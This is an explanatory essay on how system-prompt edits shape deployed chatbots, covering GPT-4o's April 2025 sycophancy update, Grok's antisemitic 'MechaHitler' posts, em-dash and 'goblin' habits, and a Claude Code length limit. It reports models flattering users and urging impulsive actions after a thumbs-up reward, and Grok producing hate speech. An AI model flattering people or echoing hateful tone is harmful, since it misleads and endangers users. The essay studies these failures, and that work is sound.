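Models built for a particular language do not necessarily represent its speakers better than large general models do. Wedgwood and colleagues asked Jais, an Arabic-focused model with 8 billion weights, to forecast answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Its forecasts moved 0.022 further from the human answers on average, while GPT-5.4's moved 0.114 closer. The difference in size may explain much of this gap. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's test of three models, the worst result for any country was the Chinese-built Qwen3 4B's on Chinese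 respondents.

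## Prompt changes in products on the market

The studies of bias and values used questions that researchers had prepared. When a company edits the system prompt of a live chatbot, the new instructions apply to whatever millions of people ask. A few companies have publicly described such edits, usually because something had gone wrong. Like case reports in medicine, these accounts can show that an effect occurred in ordinary use, but they seldom include a comparable group of users who kept the old prompt. The company has often changed other things in the same weeks, and it decides what to disclose.

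### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

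Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A user extracted the system prompts from before and after the edit, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published the difference. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one contained an instruction to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

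OpenAI confirmed that the line about the user's vibe, the obvious suspect when the two prompts are compared, did not cause the flattery. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. An OpenAI employee had at first blamed the prompt, writing that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The line may still have made the flattery worse in combination with the new weights.

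OpenAI traced the problem to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the launch. It released the model because users in a small trial liked it, even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

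The Decoder (2025) reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that prompting could not simply switch off sycophancy that fine-tuning had put into the weights. OpenAI's accounts give no figure for how much the Sunday edit helped, but the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is largely consistent with Parakhin's argument, describing system prompts as easy to modify but less influential than changes in fine-tuning.

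For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in fine-tuning. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

The trials are more informative than the fixed test, which may resemble the conversations OpenAI used in training. The trials presumably compared GPT-5 with a version of GPT-4o whose system prompt OpenAI had already adjusted, which would mean that a good deal of sycophancy remained despite the better prompt. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so we cannot attribute the whole reduction to the new reward.

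### Extreme posts from Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update the night before had accidentally brought back some outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Musk likewise blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer.

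xAI looked for the responsible lines by ablation, which here means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. It identified three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked for replies that reflected the tone of the user's post, and the third for engaging replies like those of a human. If a thread already contained hate speech, matching its tone meant producing more. xAI removed the outdated instructions and stated that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, in a passage that Wccftech reprints.

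Ablation is fairly strong evidence, because it changes the prompt but not the weights. But it shows only that these lines triggered the behaviour in this model. A model with different training might have become blunter about politics without praising Hitler. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training, and that many of the replies were false. The writer Max Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, thinks a badly worded prompt and new training data probably both contributed.

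The two explanations are compatible. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, training determines how much weight an unwanted behaviour has, and a suitable prompt can make even a rare behaviour dominant. Outsiders cannot tell how rare Grok's behaviour was, because xAI has not released the results of its ablations.

Other edits in the same fortnight complicate the story. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce some of the changes from 9 July on. The table combines them with the earlier events:

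| July 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 4–6 | xAI adds instructions to assume bias in the media and not to avoid substantiated claims that are "politically incorrect" |
| 7 | The outdated instructions return by accident |
| 8 | xAI suspends Grok's replies |
| 9 | xAI deletes the line about politically incorrect claims |
| 12 | xAI adds a similar line |
| 15 | xAI adds a line requiring "independent analysis" |

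*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the edits of 4–6 July had already led users to complain that Grok was leaning to the right. Yet xAI restored a similar permission to be politically incorrect within three days of deleting it, and The Decoder found that the repaired prompt still included an instruction to assume media bias. The company evidently did not regard either line as the main cause.

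The last edit concerned Grok 4, which xAI had released on 9 July. When users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk had said. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, so the first incident helped cause this one. In response, xAI added lines to the prompt that required independent analysis and banned web searches about Grok's own identity (Willison, 2025). xAI later extended the ban to searches that users request, which suggests that the first version had not fully worked.

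An earlier incident is easier to interpret. In May 2025, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI found that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Questions about baseball would hardly produce such answers by themselves, so there is little doubt about the cause. (*Who Controls the Conversation?* attributes the July incident to "unauthorized changes" as well, but xAI gave that explanation for May.)

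### Punctuation and goblins

Users can also write their own standing instructions, which ChatGPT calls custom instructions. Many users wanted ChatGPT to stop using em dashes, because readers had come to see them as a sign of machine-written text. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* notes that ChatGPT used to ignore such requests. OpenAI knew about the problem but had been unable to fix it, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*.

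Avoiding a punctuation mark is harder than using a required word once, because the model has to avoid the mark at every opportunity. Suppose a text has 50 places where a dash would fit, and an instruction reduces the chance of a dash at each to 1 per cent. The text will still contain at least one dash about 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now followed instructions to avoid em dashes. OpenAI more cautiously described ChatGPT as "better at not using em dashes". Ars Technica's *Forget AGI—Sam Altman celebrates ChatGPT finally following em dash formatting rules* notes that the announcement came two days after a release, apparently of GPT-5.1. If so, an instruction that had failed with the old weights worked better with new ones. In his post, Altman did not explain what had changed, and he promised fewer dashes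 only to users who ask for fewer.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the increases to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select and that was applied through a system prompt. The published parts of this prompt contain an instruction to use playful language but do not mention any creatures. Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

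OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for playing the Nerdy character well. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to favour responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to later training, which can reuse a model's own responses as examples and so spread the words to other contexts.

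In mid-March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often. Removing the prompt was therefore enough to stop much of the habit in that model's output. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

After employees noticed that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept mentioning goblins, the company added an instruction against it to the prompt. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that the ban also covers gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back, so the habit was evidently still in GPT-5.5's weights. For later models, OpenAI removed the reward that had encouraged the habit and filtered the words out of the training data. OpenAI gives no figures for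 how well the instruction or the new training worked.

Anthropic seems to use system prompts as a stopgap in the same way. Willison compared the published prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and found that the first banned the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped the ban for Opus 4.7, presumably because the new model no longer needed it. A system prompt can also update a model's knowledge between rounds of training. In August 2026, Willison noted an addition to the Claude Opus 5 prompt that was meant to prevent wrong answers about export controls.

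### A length limit in Claude Code

An instruction meant to correct one habit can make a model worse in other ways. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding assistant. The model was to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 words in a final response unless the task required more. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal testing and released the change on 16 April 2026.

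Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. Gong and Wen similarly found lower accuracy on logic problems with prompts that asked for brevity. Anthropic thinks Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems.

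Users had been complaining about Claude Code for weeks by then, mostly because of two earlier changes. On 4 March, Anthropic had reduced the default amount of thinking, a change it reversed on 7 April. On 26 March, it had introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier thinking in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, which it fixed on 10 April. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation.

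Nobody could have used those complaints to isolate the effect of the length limit. A single user might also not notice a 3 per cent drop, even though it adds up to many failed tasks across a large product. Anthropic now intends to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and to introduce risky changes gradually. Gradual introduction could also provide the missing comparison group, since some users would still have the old prompt.

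### What people expect of system prompts

Studies disagree about how reliably models follow system prompts. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) collects claims from 287 papers, most of them about what developers hope to achieve with these prompts. Some papers report that stating values in a system prompt reduces unsafe output, or that ranking the instructions keeps behaviour consistent. Others find that models lose track of instructions in long inputs, or follow low-priority instructions more reliably than high-priority ones. The papers also disagree about whether longer or shorter prompts work better.

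The review sorts claims and does not combine measurements, so it does not show how often models follow prompts. Some of the contradictions may reflect different models and tasks. Models follow system prompts partly because of fine-tuning. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. Even so, OpenAI reported that the main GPT-5 model had become worse at this in its tests.

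Governments have begun to treat system prompts as evidence about how a model behaves. Under a United States executive order of July 2025, companies that sell language models to federal agencies can disclose a system prompt to help show that a model is politically neutral. Developers who follow the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI give evaluators the system prompt, but they do not have to log later changes to it. Neumann and colleagues warn in *Prompt Governance?* that such rules may create a "false sense of control".

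The product cases support this warning. The line about matching the user's vibe did not cause GPT-4o's flattery, although it looked like the cause, and nothing in the Nerdy prompt suggested goblins. Grok's published prompt on 6 July 2025 did not contain the instructions that xAI later blamed, which returned on 7 July.

Users nevertheless want to see these prompts. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues gathered 1,309 system prompts, mostly for single-purpose chatbots, and showed examples of real prompts to 109 people. The participants overwhelmingly wanted transparency, and how much control they wanted varied with the aspect of the chatbot's behaviour. They cared particularly about privacy and freedom from bias. Finding out whether users get unbiased answers requires testing the output, because a prompt can show only whether the company asked for them. Neumann and colleagues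 note that developers rarely report such tests for their system prompts.
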